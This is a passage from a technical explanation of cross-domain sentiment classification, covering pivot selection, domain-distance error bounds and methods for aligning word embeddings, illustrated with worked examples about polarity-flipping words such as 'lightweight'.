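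Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, later combined the prediction and compression steps in a three-layer neural network. The network compresses the non-pivot words into a short list of numbers, then predicts the pivots from those numbers.

### Choosing the pivots

For part-of-speech labelling, Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira used as pivots the words that occurred more than 50 times in both domains. Frequency alone is a poor guide for sentiment, because words like "the" and "was" are frequent everywhere, and knowing which words accompany them does not help distinguish praise from complaint. The 2007 study instead chose words with high *mutual information* with the source labels, meaning words whose presence reveals a lot about whether a source review is positive. A pivot must also be frequent in the unlabelled reviews of both domains,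 because otherwise the program could not learn which words accompany it.

Cui, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Pivot Selection Strategies for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, write the score of a word $w$ for a set of reviews $D$, such as the positive source reviews, as

$$\mathrm{MI}(w,D)=p(w,D)\,\log\frac{p(w,D)}{p(w)\,p(D)}$$

The fraction is the one inside pointwise mutual information, and the factor $p(w,D)$ in front favours common words over rare ones.

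Suppose the source consists of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative camera reviews, and "excellent" occurs in 100 of them, 90 of which are positive. As fractions of all reviews, $p(w,D)$ is 0.045, $p(w)$ is 0.05 and $p(D)$ is 0.5, so the score is 0.045 × log(1.8), or about 0.026. A word that occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews scores 0. If "lightweight" also occurs in 100 reviews, 90 of them positive, it gets the same score as "excellent". The formula uses only camera reviews, so the target affects the choice only through the requirement that the word be frequent there. "Lightweight" may well meet that requirement in film reviews, where it is used as an insult.

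A flipped pivot can do more damage than an ordinary flipped word, because the error spreads to words associated with it. Suppose the source domain is cameras, the target is films, and the only pivots are "excellent" and the flipped word "lightweight". The camera word "compact" has a weight of 1 for "excellent" and 0.5 for "lightweight", and the film word "forgettable" has weights of −1 and 0.5. The main direction of the decomposition then correctly places "compact" at 0.71 and "forgettable" at −0.71. If both weights for "lightweight" rise to 2, the main direction places both words at 0.71, and a classifier that learned from camera reviews to treat this feature as praise will count "forgettable" as praise too. In practice, hundreds of other pivots would outweigh one flipped pivot, so the damage depends on how many pivots flip and how strongly other words are associated with them.

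Cui and colleagues compared mutual information with plain frequency and pointwise mutual information for choosing pivots, computing each either from source labels or from unlabelled text alone. Using source labels usually produced better sentiment classifiers. Frequency and pointwise mutual information did better than mutual information, which the 2007 study had recommended, though no rule was best for every pair of domains. With labels, their frequency rule ranks a word by the difference between its counts in positive and negative source reviews. This would exclude "the" and "was" but still include "lightweight". None of the rules uses target labels, so none can exclude a word because its polarity flips between domains. Other researchers have used pivots to link separate word vectors for each domain, and their methods can have the same weakness.

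*Spectral feature alignment*, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2010, uses pivots differently. As Cui and colleagues describe it, the algorithm divides all words into domain-independent and domain-specific ones by measuring their mutual information with the domain instead of with the rating. A word that is about equally common in both domains reveals little about where a review came from, so it counts as domain-independent. The algorithm then draws a graph that links each domain-specific word to the domain-independent words in the same reviews, and weights each link by how often the two words occur together. After adjusting for how common each word is, it extracts the main directions of the graph. Domain-specific words with similar links end up close together, so "durable" lands near "gripping" if both often occur alongside "excellent". As in structural correspondence learning, these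 directions become extra features for a classifier trained on the source. Cui and colleagues note that the algorithm runs faster, but that some words don't fit clearly into either group. For example, if "lightweight" is equally common in camera and film reviews, the algorithm will treat it as domain-independent, even though it has opposite polarity in the two domains.

### Domain distance and a bound on the error

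It would be useful to know before labelling anything whether a classifier will transfer. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira identified a measure of similarity between domains that correlates well with how well a classifier adapts, and suggested using it to pick a few domains to label. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, explain how to compute such a distance from unlabelled reviews. Mark every source review 0 and every target review 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If $e$ is the share it gets wrong, when the two domains supply equal numbers of reviews, then

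$$\text{domain distance}=2\,(1-2e)$$

The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance ($e$ = 0.5), 1 at 25% error, and 2, the maximum, if it is never wrong. *Unsupervised Sentiment Analysis by Transferring Multi-source Knowledge* reports that accuracy was higher when this kind of distance between source and target was smaller. In its figures, electronics and kitchen reviews were the best sources for each other, but for books the choice of source made a difference of less than 0.4 points.

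Ben-David and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly a classifier can do. For any classifier $h$ in a given family, such as all linear classifiers,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

$\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the source, which training makes small. $d(S,T)$ is a distance between the domains. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

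To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be that best joint classifier. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement. The disagreement rates on the target and source differ by at most half the distance, because the distance is defined as twice the largest such difference for any two classifiers in the family. On the source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

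The distance in the theorem is therefore slightly different from the one people compute. It measures how well the domains can be separated by where two classifiers disagree, while the practical one uses a single classifier. For linear classifiers, the theorem's distance is at least as large as the practical one, since one of the two classifiers can be one that always predicts "negative".

When the distance between domains is estimated from a finite sample, the bound has one more term, $4\sqrt{(2V\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta))/m}$, where $m$ is the number of unlabelled reviews from each domain, $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and $V$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. For a linear classifier on word vectors of 100 numbers, $V$ is 101. With 4,000 reviews per domain and $\delta$ at 0.05, this term alone is about 2.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing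 it to 0.1 would take about five million reviews per domain. The bound is useful for separating the sources of error, but it gives no numerical guarantee at the size of the Amazon data.

It separates differences in text, which can be measured from unlabelled reviews, from conflicts in labels, which can't. In an extreme case, the source contains only camera reviews with the text "very lightweight" from the previous section, 90% of them positive, and the target contains only novel reviews with the same text, 10% of them positive. No classifier can tell the domains apart, so the distance is 0. A classifier trained on the source would answer "positive", with a source error of 0.1 and a target error of 0.9. Answering "negative" reverses the two errors. Either way they add up to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1.

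Many adaptation methods nonetheless try to reduce the distance by changing how the program represents reviews until source and target look alike. This can raise $\lambda$. Suppose every source review is "lightweight camera", a positive review, and every target review is "lightweight plot", a negative one. The domains are perfectly separable, so the distance is 2, but $\lambda$ is 0 because a classifier that gives "camera" a high value and "plot" a low one gets both right. Deleting "camera" and "plot" makes the domains look alike and reduces the distance to 0, but it raises $\lambda$ to 1 because no classifier can get both right from "lightweight" alone. With no source error, the bound is 1 both before and after the deletion.

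Real domains are less extreme than this. Ben-David and colleagues expect labelling rules to differ little between domains in practice, and consider positive and negative sentiment largely stable. If they are right, $\lambda$ is small for most pairs and reducing the distance between domains should help, but it doesn't always. In *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation*, three general methods for bringing two domains' statistics closer together did worse on average on the Amazon reviews than classifiers with no adaptation. A method that instead modelled the change word by word did best on many of the pairs. The experiment doesn't show whether flipped words caused the failures.

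### Adding a few labelled target reviews

Without target labels, nobody can measure $\lambda$ or find out which pivots flip. Even a few labels change the situation. Ben-David and colleagues study a classifier that minimises a weighted mixture of the two errors,

$$\varepsilon_\alpha(h)=\alpha\,\varepsilon_T(h)+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_S(h)$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0, for source reviews only, to 1, for target reviews only. They prove that this mixture differs from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda\right)$. Conflicting labels therefore matter less as the weight on target reviews grows. In the "very lightweight" example, the classifier switches from "positive" to "negative" as soon as $\alpha$ passes 0.5, and its error on novels drops from 90% to 10%.

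Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would remove the conflict, but the classifier would learn from only a handful of reviews and ignore thousands. The best value depends on how far apart the domains are and how many labelled reviews each supplies. On sentiment data, Ben-David and colleagues found that intermediate values worked better than training on the source alone, training on the target alone or weighting all reviews equally.

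The 2006 part-of-speech experiment suggests how much a few labels from the new domain can help. A program trained on just 500 labelled biomedical sentences reached 94.5% accuracy on the biomedical test set. A program trained on 40,000 labelled newspaper sentences with structural correspondence learning, but no biomedical labels, reached 88.9%. Using both sets of labels with structural correspondence learning gave 96.1%. The gap may be smaller for sentiment, because each review has only one rating, while every word in a sentence has a part-of-speech label, so 500 sentences provide thousands of labels.

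### What a test on 400 reviews can detect

To measure an in-domain ceiling, researchers have to train on some target reviews and test on others. A common split of the 2,000 labelled reviews uses 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ test reviews right, the usual 95% interval around that share is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 test reviews and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 3.9 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 84%. Papers that never train on the target domain's labels can test on all 2,000 of its labeled reviews, as *Graph Adaptive Semantic Transfer for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* does. At the same accuracy, the interval is then plus or minus 1.8 points.

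Comparing two classifiers on the same test reviews gives a somewhat more precise result, because only the reviews that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. Suppose that on 400 reviews an adapted classifier corrects 25 of the baseline's mistakes and makes 15 new ones. Its accuracy is 2.5 points higher, with an interval of plus or minus 3.1, so the improvement could still be chance. This uncertainty matters most for the pairs where transfer already works. If the baseline is 5 points below the ceiling, a 46% cut in transfer loss amounts to about nine reviews out of 400. Averages over all twelve pairs are more precise, but less precise than averages over twelve separate experiments, because the three pairs that share a target usually share its test reviews.

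The equal numbers of positive and negative reviews are also artificial. Consider a classifier that gets 90% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones right. On balanced data its accuracy is 80%, and 87.5% of the reviews it marks as negative are negative. If 80% of a shop's reviews are positive, its accuracy rises to 86%, but only 64% of the reviews it marks as negative are negative. Balancing every domain also hides any differences in customer satisfaction between categories, which would be another source of error when a classifier trained on one category is used on another.

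A single accuracy figure doesn't show which words caused the errors. A transfer loss of 10 points could come almost entirely from missing words, or from a mixture of missing words and words whose sentiment flips. A test set of this size is usually too small to distinguish the two cases. If "lightweight" occurs in 1% of film reviews, about four of the 400 contain it, and getting all four wrong would lower accuracy by one point, well within the 3.9-point interval. To measure how much one word lowers accuracy, a researcher would have to gather many reviews that contain it and classify each twice, with and without the word.

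## Separate vectors for each domain, tied at shared words

An averaging classifier can count "lightweight" as praise for a camera and as a complaint about a film only if the word has a different vector in each domain. Running skip-gram separately on camera reviews and film reviews easily gives the word two vectors. But a classifier trained on the camera vectors won't work on the film vectors, because the axes of the two sets are unrelated.

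### Why the axes don't match

The skip-gram objective depends on the vectors only through the dot products of words with their neighbours. If $R$ is a rotation, applying it to every vector in a set leaves all of those dot products unchanged:

$$(Rv)\cdot(Rv')=v\cdot v'$$

A rotated set of vectors therefore fits the text exactly as well as the original, and the random starting values determine which one training produces. Even two runs on the same reviews usually end up with different axes.

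If the vector for "good" is (3, 1) and the vector for "bad" is (3, −1), a classifier with weights (0, 1) scores them +1 and −1. Rotating both vectors a quarter turn counterclockwise moves them to (−1, 3) and (1, 3). Their cosine similarity is still 0.8, but the same classifier now scores both +3.

For the same reason, the distance between the camera vector and the film vector of "lightweight" is meaningless until the two sets of vectors share the same axes. Aligning the sets requires anchor words, which must mean the same thing in both domains. If each vector has 300 numbers, 300 anchors are enough to determine the rotation, as long as none of their vectors is a linear combination of the others. Alignment methods differ mainly in which anchors they use and how strongly they keep each anchor's two vectors close together.

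### Pivots as anchors

The 2015 method of Bollegala and colleagues trains both sets at once, with pivots as the anchors. Each pivot $c$ has a source vector $c_S$ and a target vector $c_T$. Every other word in the method occurs in only one of the two domains, so it has a single vector. Within each domain, the program learns to predict these one-domain words from the pivots that occur near them in the same sentence. For a pivot $c$ and a companion word $w$ in a source review, it draws five other words $w^*$ that don't occur in the review and adds this *hinge loss* for each:

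$$\max\left(0,\;1-c_S\cdot w_S+c_S\cdot w^*_S\right)$$

The loss is zero when the real companion's dot product with the pivot exceeds the random word's by at least 1. If the two dot products are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.3, and training moves $w$ towards the pivot and $w^*$ away from it. The target domain uses the same loss with its own vectors.

On their own, these losses would leave the two sets as free to rotate as skip-gram does. A penalty on the distance between each pivot's two vectors connects them:

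$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i}\left\lVert c_S^{(i)}-c_T^{(i)}\right\rVert^2$$

If "excellent" has nearly the same vector in both domains, then "gripping" in book reviews and "durable" in kitchen reviews both move towards it and end up near each other.

The program chooses pivots by how evenly they occur in the two domains. It divides the pointwise mutual information of a word $x$ and a domain by its largest possible value, and takes the smaller of the two results:

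$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\min\big(\mathrm{NPMI}(x,S),\,\mathrm{NPMI}(x,T)\big),\qquad \mathrm{NPMI}(x,S)=\frac{1}{-\log p(x,S)}\,\log\frac{p(x,S)}{p(x)\,p(S)}$$

Suppose the calculation uses only text from the two domains, in equal amounts. A word that is more common in one domain has a positive value there and a negative value in the other, so its score is negative. For example, a word that occurs in 1% of all sentences, with 90% of those in film reviews, scores −0.23. Any word that is equally common in both domains gets the highest possible score, 0. That includes "lightweight" if it is as common in camera reviews as in film reviews.

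Bollegala and colleagues chose this rule because pivots picked from source ratings might not have the same sentiment in the target domain. Their rule doesn't use ratings, so it can't guarantee matching sentiment either.

### How the classifier reads a film review

The classifier learns a weight $\theta$ for each word from labelled source reviews. It then scores a target review $h$ by comparing its words with the source words it knows:

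$$\psi(h)=\sum_{c\in h}\sum_{c'}\theta(c')\cos(c'_S,c_S)+\sum_{w\in h}\sum_{w'}\theta(w')\cos(w'_S,w_T)$$

The first part covers the pivots in the review, and the second covers the words that occur only in the target domain.

Suppose a classifier trained on camera reviews gives weights of +1 to "lightweight" and "compact" and −1 to "disappointing" and "blurry". "Lightweight" and "disappointing" are pivots, while "compact" and "blurry" occur only in camera reviews. Now it classifies the film review "lightweight, forgettable". The film vector of "forgettable" has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with "compact" and 0.6 with "blurry", so the word contributes 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, even though it never occurred in a camera review. "Lightweight" has a similarity of 1 with itself and, say, 0.2 with "disappointing", so it contributes 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. The total is +0.3, and the classifier calls the review positive.

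The mistake comes from the first part of the formula, which looks up pivots by their source vectors. The film vector of "lightweight" might have a similarity of 0.4 with the camera vector and 0.7 with "disappointing". Using the film vector would change the word's contribution to −0.3 and the total to −0.8, which is correct. Bollegala and colleagues present their method as a solution to both missing words and words that change sentiment, but its classifier never uses a pivot's second vector. A word that changes sentiment between domains occurs in both, so it can't be one of the one-domain words either. The separate film vector helps only indirectly, by letting film words such as "forgettable" end up near it during training.

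### Results on the twelve Amazon pairs

Bollegala and colleagues tested the method on the four Amazon domains, with the usual split of the labelled reviews. They used 500 pivots and 500 one-domain words from each domain. Their method had the highest accuracy on all twelve domain pairs, although the paper shows the accuracies only in bar charts.

Overall, the improvement was significant over a classifier with no adaptation, an earlier method by Bollegala and other researchers, and GloVe vectors trained separately on each domain. The GloVe comparison is the most relevant to the problem of unrelated axes. When the vectors are trained separately, the second part of the formula compares a film word with camera words on different axes, so the similarities are close to arbitrary.

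The results were statistically comparable with those of structural correspondence learning and spectral feature alignment, neither of which learns word vectors. The method still ranked first on all twelve domain pairs, which is some evidence that it is better, though weaker evidence than twelve independent wins would be.

Having two vectors per pivot seems to have contributed little. On a separate pair of domains, films and computers, accuracy hardly changed as $\lambda$ went from 0.001 to 1,000. At 1,000 the penalty is so strong that a pivot's two vectors are probably almost identical, so the benefit probably comes from placing words specific to one domain on common axes rather than from recording how pivots differ.

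### Tying every shared word by its frequency

The pivot method gives vectors only to the 1,500 words and phrases it selects. Yang and colleagues point out that it learns nothing about the many words that are neither pivots nor selected one-domain words. Their own method covers the whole vocabulary. It first trains ordinary skip-gram vectors $w_s$ on the source text. It then trains target vectors $w_t$ with the skip-gram objective $\mathcal{L}_T$ minus a penalty for moving away from the source:

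$$\mathcal{L}_T-\sum_{w}a_w\,\lVert w_t-w_s\rVert^2$$

The sum runs over all the words that occur in both domains. The weight $a_w$ decides how firmly the method holds each word to its source vector:

$$a_w=\sigma\big(\lambda\,\phi(w)\big),\qquad \phi(w)=\frac{2F_s(w)F_t(w)}{F_s(w)+F_t(w)}$$

$F_s(w)$ and $F_t(w)$ are the word's frequencies in the two domains, each divided by the frequency of the 21st most common word. $\phi$ is based on the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, a standard measure of similarity, and is high only if the word is common in both domains. Yang and colleagues reason that such words probably keep their meaning, while domain-specific words tend to be much more frequent in one domain than in the other.

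They tested the vectors on 84,919 film reviews from IMDB and 231,163 reviews from Yelp, using each collection in turn as the source and varying how much of the training data they used. They measured $F_1$, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Their vectors beat every alternative at every training size, except with IMDB as the source and 20% of the data. With all the data, they were significantly better than Bollegala and colleagues' method in both directions. The pivot method did well on small training sets but didn't improve significantly with more data, perhaps because its vocabulary stays the same size however much text there is.

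A second test shows the harm a distant source domain can do. The task was to find the people and organisations named in tweets and identify the opinion expressed about each. The source was Wikipedia and the target was a large collection of tweets.

| Vectors added to the basic word features | $F_1$, English tweets | $F_1$, Spanish tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 42.7 |
| Wikipedia | 39.8 | 43.1 |
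| Tweets | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| One set from both texts pooled | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Both sets side by side | 42.7 | 43.6 |
| Bollegala and colleagues | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 43.1 | 43.9 |

In English, Wikipedia vectors did worse than no vectors, and pooling Wikipedia with the tweets lost most of the gain from using tweets alone. Tying the vectors did best in both languages, but it beat vectors from tweets alone by only 0.6 and 0.5 points. The English differences were measured on about 235 tweets, the tenth of the 2,350 labelled English tweets held out for evaluation.

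### Are frequent words stable?

Both methods assume that a word common in both domains means the same in both. Yang and colleagues' formula shows what happens when this is false. The weights below use invented frequencies and $\lambda = 10$, the value in the sample command of *cross domain embedding*, the code for their method.

| Word | Source frequency | Target frequency | $\phi$ | $a_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
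| great | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.996 |
| lightweight (polarity flips) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.953 |
| plot (rare in the source) | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.505 |

The method holds the flipped word to its source vector almost as firmly as it holds "great". Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help much, because a large value pushes both weights towards 1, a small one pushes both towards 0.5, and no value separates them by more than about 0.13. A flipped word that was more frequent than "great" in both domains would get the higher weight.

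Since $\phi$ is never negative, $a_w$ is at least 0.5, so the method ties every shared word to the source at least half as strongly as the most stable one. As an invented example, suppose the first number of the vector for "lightweight" is 0.8 in camera reviews, and the film text alone would put it at −0.7, with a pull equal to a penalty of weight 1. If $a_w$ is 0.953, the number settles at (−0.7 + 0.953 × 0.8)/1.953, or about +0.03. If $a_w$ is 0.5, it settles at −0.2. Even the weakest tie therefore removes a third of the difference between the two domains, and most of the negative value that a film classifier needs. The film text pulls harder when there are more film reviews, so a large target collection can partly overcome the tie.

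In *Learning Word Embeddings with Domain Awareness*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2019) examined the vectors that Yang and colleagues' method produces, with Wikipedia as the source and IMDB reviews as the target. Frequent words ended up close to their source vectors, while infrequent words stayed far from theirs. Most words scored low on $\phi$, so the source had little influence on most of the vocabulary. This is more extreme than the formula suggests, since the weights differ by at most a factor of two. Perhaps training updates a rare word too few times to move its vector far from its random starting point.

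On IMDB sentiment, the tied vectors reached 91.22% accuracy. Among vectors trained on the reviews alone, skip-gram reached 90.67%, and a close relative that predicts a word from its neighbours reached 91.10%. With 25,000 test reviews, the 95% interval around each figure is about ±0.35 points.

Wang and colleagues get better results by using pairs of words instead of single-word frequencies. During training on Wikipedia, their best method gives extra weight to a neighbouring word if the pair also occurs together in the film reviews. It reached 92.34%. Pairs are a more promising signal for a word like "lightweight", whose frequency can be the same in two domains while its neighbours differ. But all of these classifiers learned from labelled film reviews, so the test measures the quality of the vectors, not transfer between domains.

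Work on choosing pivots for structural correspondence learning gives more evidence against the assumption. *Simplified Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Miller, 2019) replaced the usual pivots with randomly chosen frequent words and phrases. Accuracy when training on books and testing on electronics fell from 74.4% to 72.4%, so frequency alone is a worse guide than source ratings. But of the 100 pivots that mutual information picks from book ratings, only 26 are also among the 100 it picks from electronics ratings. The other 74 include "pages" and "writing", which are of little use in judging a radio, and "flat", which may mean something different there.

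Miller also measured how much accuracy could improve with better pivots. Choosing pivots by the target domain's ratings, while still training the classifier only on source ratings, raised average accuracy over the twelve Amazon pairs from 79.8% to 82.1%. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 82.8% when going from kitchen appliances to DVDs, but fell slightly from electronics to kitchen appliances. These gains are probably a little too high, because Miller chose the pivots using ratings from the same reviews used to test the classifier.

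*Domain-Adaptive Text Classification with Structured Knowledge from Unlabeled Data* (2022) describes a way to check polarity in both domains without target ratings. A classifier predicts labels for the target reviews, and the program gives preference to pivots that strongly indicate the same label in both domains. Because the first estimates come from source ratings, a classifier that has learned "lightweight" as praise may label film reviews containing it as positive, making the word wrongly appear to be praise in both domains. The other words in a long review could correct this error.

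### One map for the whole vocabulary

A different way to connect two sets of vectors is to leave them as they are and learn how to translate between them. Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde (2018), in *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation*, borrowed this idea from work on translating between languages. Their program learns two matrices, $M$ for source vectors and $M'$ for target vectors, which map both sets into one shared space. It minimises

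$$\alpha H+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert s_iM-t_iM'\rVert^2$$

Here $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the source and target vectors of the $i$th of $n$ anchor words, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. $H$ is the penalty for wrong sentiment predictions on labelled source reviews. Without it, the program could minimise the second term by mapping every word to zero. The program classifies a source review by averaging its word vectors and multiplying by $M$. For a target review, it averages the target vectors and multiplies by $M'$.

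Fitting one map $M'$ to all the anchors distorts the vector of a flipped word less than a separate penalty for each word does. The anchor list pairs "lightweight" with itself, which pulls its camera and film vectors together, but $M'$ is fitted to 20,000 anchors at once and can't make an exception for one of them. If most of the others fit a common map, $M'$ will put the film vector of "lightweight" near that of "forgettable", and the classifier can treat it as negative.

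The Amazon experiment couldn't test this, because Barnes and colleagues trained a single set of vectors on the unlabelled reviews of all four domains, so "lightweight" had the same vector in every domain before the projection. They acknowledge this disadvantage and suggest trying domain-specific vectors. About 86% of the pooled reviews were about books, with only 21,009 on electronics and 17,856 on kitchen appliances, so the vectors mostly reflect how people write about books.

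For a second target, they used tweets labelled positive or negative, with separate vectors trained on about eight million words of tweets. The measure there is macro $F_1$, the average of the $F_1$ scores for positive and negative tweets. Averaging their published results over the pairs gives these figures:

| Method | Accuracy, twelve Amazon pairs | Macro $F_1$, eight pairs from reviews to tweets |
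|---|---|---|
| No adaptation (word counts) | 73.1 | 59.0 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 76.0 | 49.9 |
| Neural structural correspondence learning | 78.1 | 59.4 |
| Two projections | 74.5 | 65.4 |

The denoising autoencoder learns to rebuild a review from a version with some words missing. It labeled almost all tweets positive and, in the worst case, misclassified 98% of the negative ones.

On Amazon reviews, the projections were barely better than no adaptation. When transferring from kitchen appliances to electronics, they were much worse than no adaptation, at 70.8% against 81.6%. Barnes and colleagues attribute the weak results on these two domains to poor vectors, and the nearest neighbours they print support this. For example, the neighbours of "indispensable" include "non-western" and "career.this", which is two words joined by a missing space.

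On tweets, the projections led by about six points. Part of that lead may come from using word vectors, since the competing methods mainly rely on the words and phrases themselves. A tweet has only about 17 of these, compared with 76 for an Amazon review, so a classifier that has never seen most of them has little evidence to use. The second matrix also matters, because when Barnes and colleagues removed it and applied $M$ to both domains, the classifier still learned to label book reviews but not tweets.

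They also tried different anchors for the pair of book reviews and tweets. About 20,000 frequent words from a general collection of English worked better than 1,130 words from a sentiment lexicon, though the lexicon did slightly better between similar domains. When domains are far apart, having many anchors seems to make up for some being unreliable, probably because a single map averages out their errors.

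### Joining general-purpose vectors to a small domain's own

Many domains have too little text to train good vectors. In *Domain Adapted Word Embeddings for Improved Sentiment Classification*, Sarma, Liang and Sethares (2018) worked with messages from a discussion forum for people recovering from alcohol addiction. "Party" may have very different connotations there than on a dating site, but 2,500 messages are far too few to learn that from scratch. Sarma and colleagues combined general-purpose vectors, which cover many words, with vectors trained on the domain's own text, which reflect local usage.

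The tool is *canonical correlation analysis*. It looks for a direction $\phi_D$ among the domain vectors $w_D$ and a direction $\phi_G$ among the general vectors $w_G$ such that the numbers they give to the shared words agree as closely as possible:

$$\max_{\phi_D,\phi_G}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(w_D\cdot\phi_D)(w_G\cdot\phi_G)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(w_D\cdot\phi_D)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(w_G\cdot\phi_G)^2\big]}}$$

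The method then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The two sets of vectors don't need to share axes, because the method finds the matching directions itself. Each word's new vector is the average of its two projections. A *kernel* version first transforms the vectors so that it can also find nonlinear relationships between them.

Sarma and colleagues trained a classifier on each of several small collections. Three of them contain 1,000 labelled reviews each, from Yelp, Amazon and IMDB. The table shows average $F_1$ over ten splits of the data.

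| Vectors | Yelp | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skip-gram | 78.3 | 80.5 | 74.9 |
| General GloVe, from web pages | 76.7 | 81.6 | 62.4 |
| Domain text only | 71.2 | 73.9 | 69.8 |
| Skip-gram and domain, kernel method | 83.4 | 82.6 | 79.0 |
| GloVe and domain, kernel method | 85.4 | 85.5 | 54.4 |
| Skip-gram and domain, joined end to end and compressed | 83.5 | 86.2 | 51.8 |

With skip-gram, the kernel method beat both sets of vectors it combines on all three collections, outscoring the better set by 2 to 5 points. The standard deviations are mostly 2 to 4 points, so the Amazon gain is doubtful. On Amazon, simply joining the two vectors end to end and compressing the result gave the highest $F_1$.

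On IMDB, a classifier using the web GloVe vectors had a 50% chance of ranking a random positive review above a random negative one, which is no better than guessing. Sarma and colleagues don't explain this result. Yu and colleagues got 85.7% accuracy on film sentences with GloVe, so a fault in the experiment seems more likely than a real difference between film language and web language.

Averaging also has the same problem as pooling the text, except that the mixture is fixed at half and half. A word such as "lightweight" ends up nearly neutral, whatever reviewers mean by it. A follow-up paper, *Shallow Domain Adaptive Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis* (Sarma, Liang and Sethares, 2019), adds a layer that learns the two weights from labelled text, and reports gains of 2 to 8% over standard networks without that layer. But the layer appears to apply the same pair of weights to every word,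 so it can't favour the domain vector for "party" but the general one for "excellent".

The follow-up also tested whether adapted vectors can be used to find words that two groups use differently. Sarma and colleagues built separate vectors from 1,000 tweets by liberal users and 1,000 by conservative users, mapped both sets into one space, and ranked the 1,573 shared words by the distance between their two vectors. An existing list of key political concepts, such as "freedom" and "insurance", included 74 of the shared words. At least 20 of those 74 were among the 200 words whose vectors were furthest apart, compared with about 9 expected by chance (probability about 0.0005).

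Randomly chosen words are a weak comparison, though, because the distance between two vectors also depends on how often each word occurs, and political concepts probably differ in frequency from the other shared words. Comparing them with equally frequent nonpolitical words would have been more convincing.

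## A model that estimates which words keep their meaning

Star ratings might distinguish "great" from "lightweight", even though word frequency can't. "Great" goes with high ratings for nearly everything, while "lightweight" goes with high ratings for cameras and low ones for novels. Shi and colleagues combine ratings with neighbouring words to estimate how likely each word is to be *domain-common*, meaning that it has much the same sense and sentiment in two domains. Other words are *domain-specific*.

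### Three vectors and a probability

In a model of two domains, each word $w$ has a common vector $u_w$ and a separate vector $u_w^d$ for each domain $d$. It also has a hidden variable $z_w$, which is 1 if the word is domain-common and 0 if it is domain-specific. Because $z_w$ is hidden, the model uses the probability that the word is domain-common, $p(z_w=1)$.

Like skip-gram, the model has to predict the words near $w$. In a review from domain $d$, it gives a neighbour $c$ the probability

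$$p(c\mid w)=p(z_w=1)\,\frac{e^{u_w\cdot v'_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{u_w\cdot v'_{c'}}}+p(z_w=0)\,\frac{e^{u_w^d\cdot v'_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{u_w^d\cdot v'_{c'}}}$$

Here $v'_c$ is the vector of $c$ as a neighbour, and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. The model makes one prediction from the common vector and another from the domain's own vector, then mixes them according to how likely the word is to be domain-common.

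Every word must also predict whether the review around it is positive ($y=1$):

$$p(y=1\mid w)=p(z_w=1)\,\sigma(u_w\cdot s)+p(z_w=0)\,\sigma(u_w^d\cdot s)$$

The model learns the vector $s$, which marks the direction of praise, along with the other vectors. "Good" and "bad" have similar neighbours but occur in reviews with different ratings, so this part of the model moves their vectors apart. Training adjusts the vectors and probabilities to make the actual neighbours and ratings as likely as possible.

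Both domains share the neighbour vectors $v'$ and the direction $s$, so their axes are comparable without any anchor words. Rotating only the camera vectors would change their dot products with $v'$ and make the predictions worse. This sharing assumes that words behave alike as neighbours in both domains. For example, "lightweight" has separate camera and novel vectors when it is the current word, but only one vector when it is a neighbour.

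### The estimation loop

The program has a circular problem. It needs good vectors to judge which words are domain-common, and it needs to know which words are domain-common to learn good vectors. *Expectation-maximisation* is a standard way out, which alternates between guessing the hidden values and improving everything else on the basis of the guess:

1. The program starts with initial vectors and an initial probability for every word.
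2. For each occurrence of a word, it checks how well the common vector and the domain vector explain the neighbours and the rating. From this it calculates the probability that the occurrence is domain-common.
3. It sets the word's overall probability to the average over all of its occurrences.
4. It adjusts the vectors to improve their predictions, giving each vector more weight on the occurrences it explains well.

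Shi and colleagues repeat the loop 100 times. The calculation in step 2 is Bayes' rule. If $C$ is the set of neighbours, then

$$p(z_w=1\mid C,y)=\frac{p(z_w=1)\;p(y\mid w,z_w=1)\prod_{c\in C}p(c\mid w,z_w=1)}{\sum_{k\in\{0,1\}}p(z_w=k)\;p(y\mid w,z_w=k)\prod_{c\in C}p(c\mid w,z_w=k)}$$

Suppose the two domains are electronics and books, and the program reaches "lightweight" in a positive camera review, with "pocket" as its only neighbour. These numbers are invented:

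| | Common vector | Electronics vector |
|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
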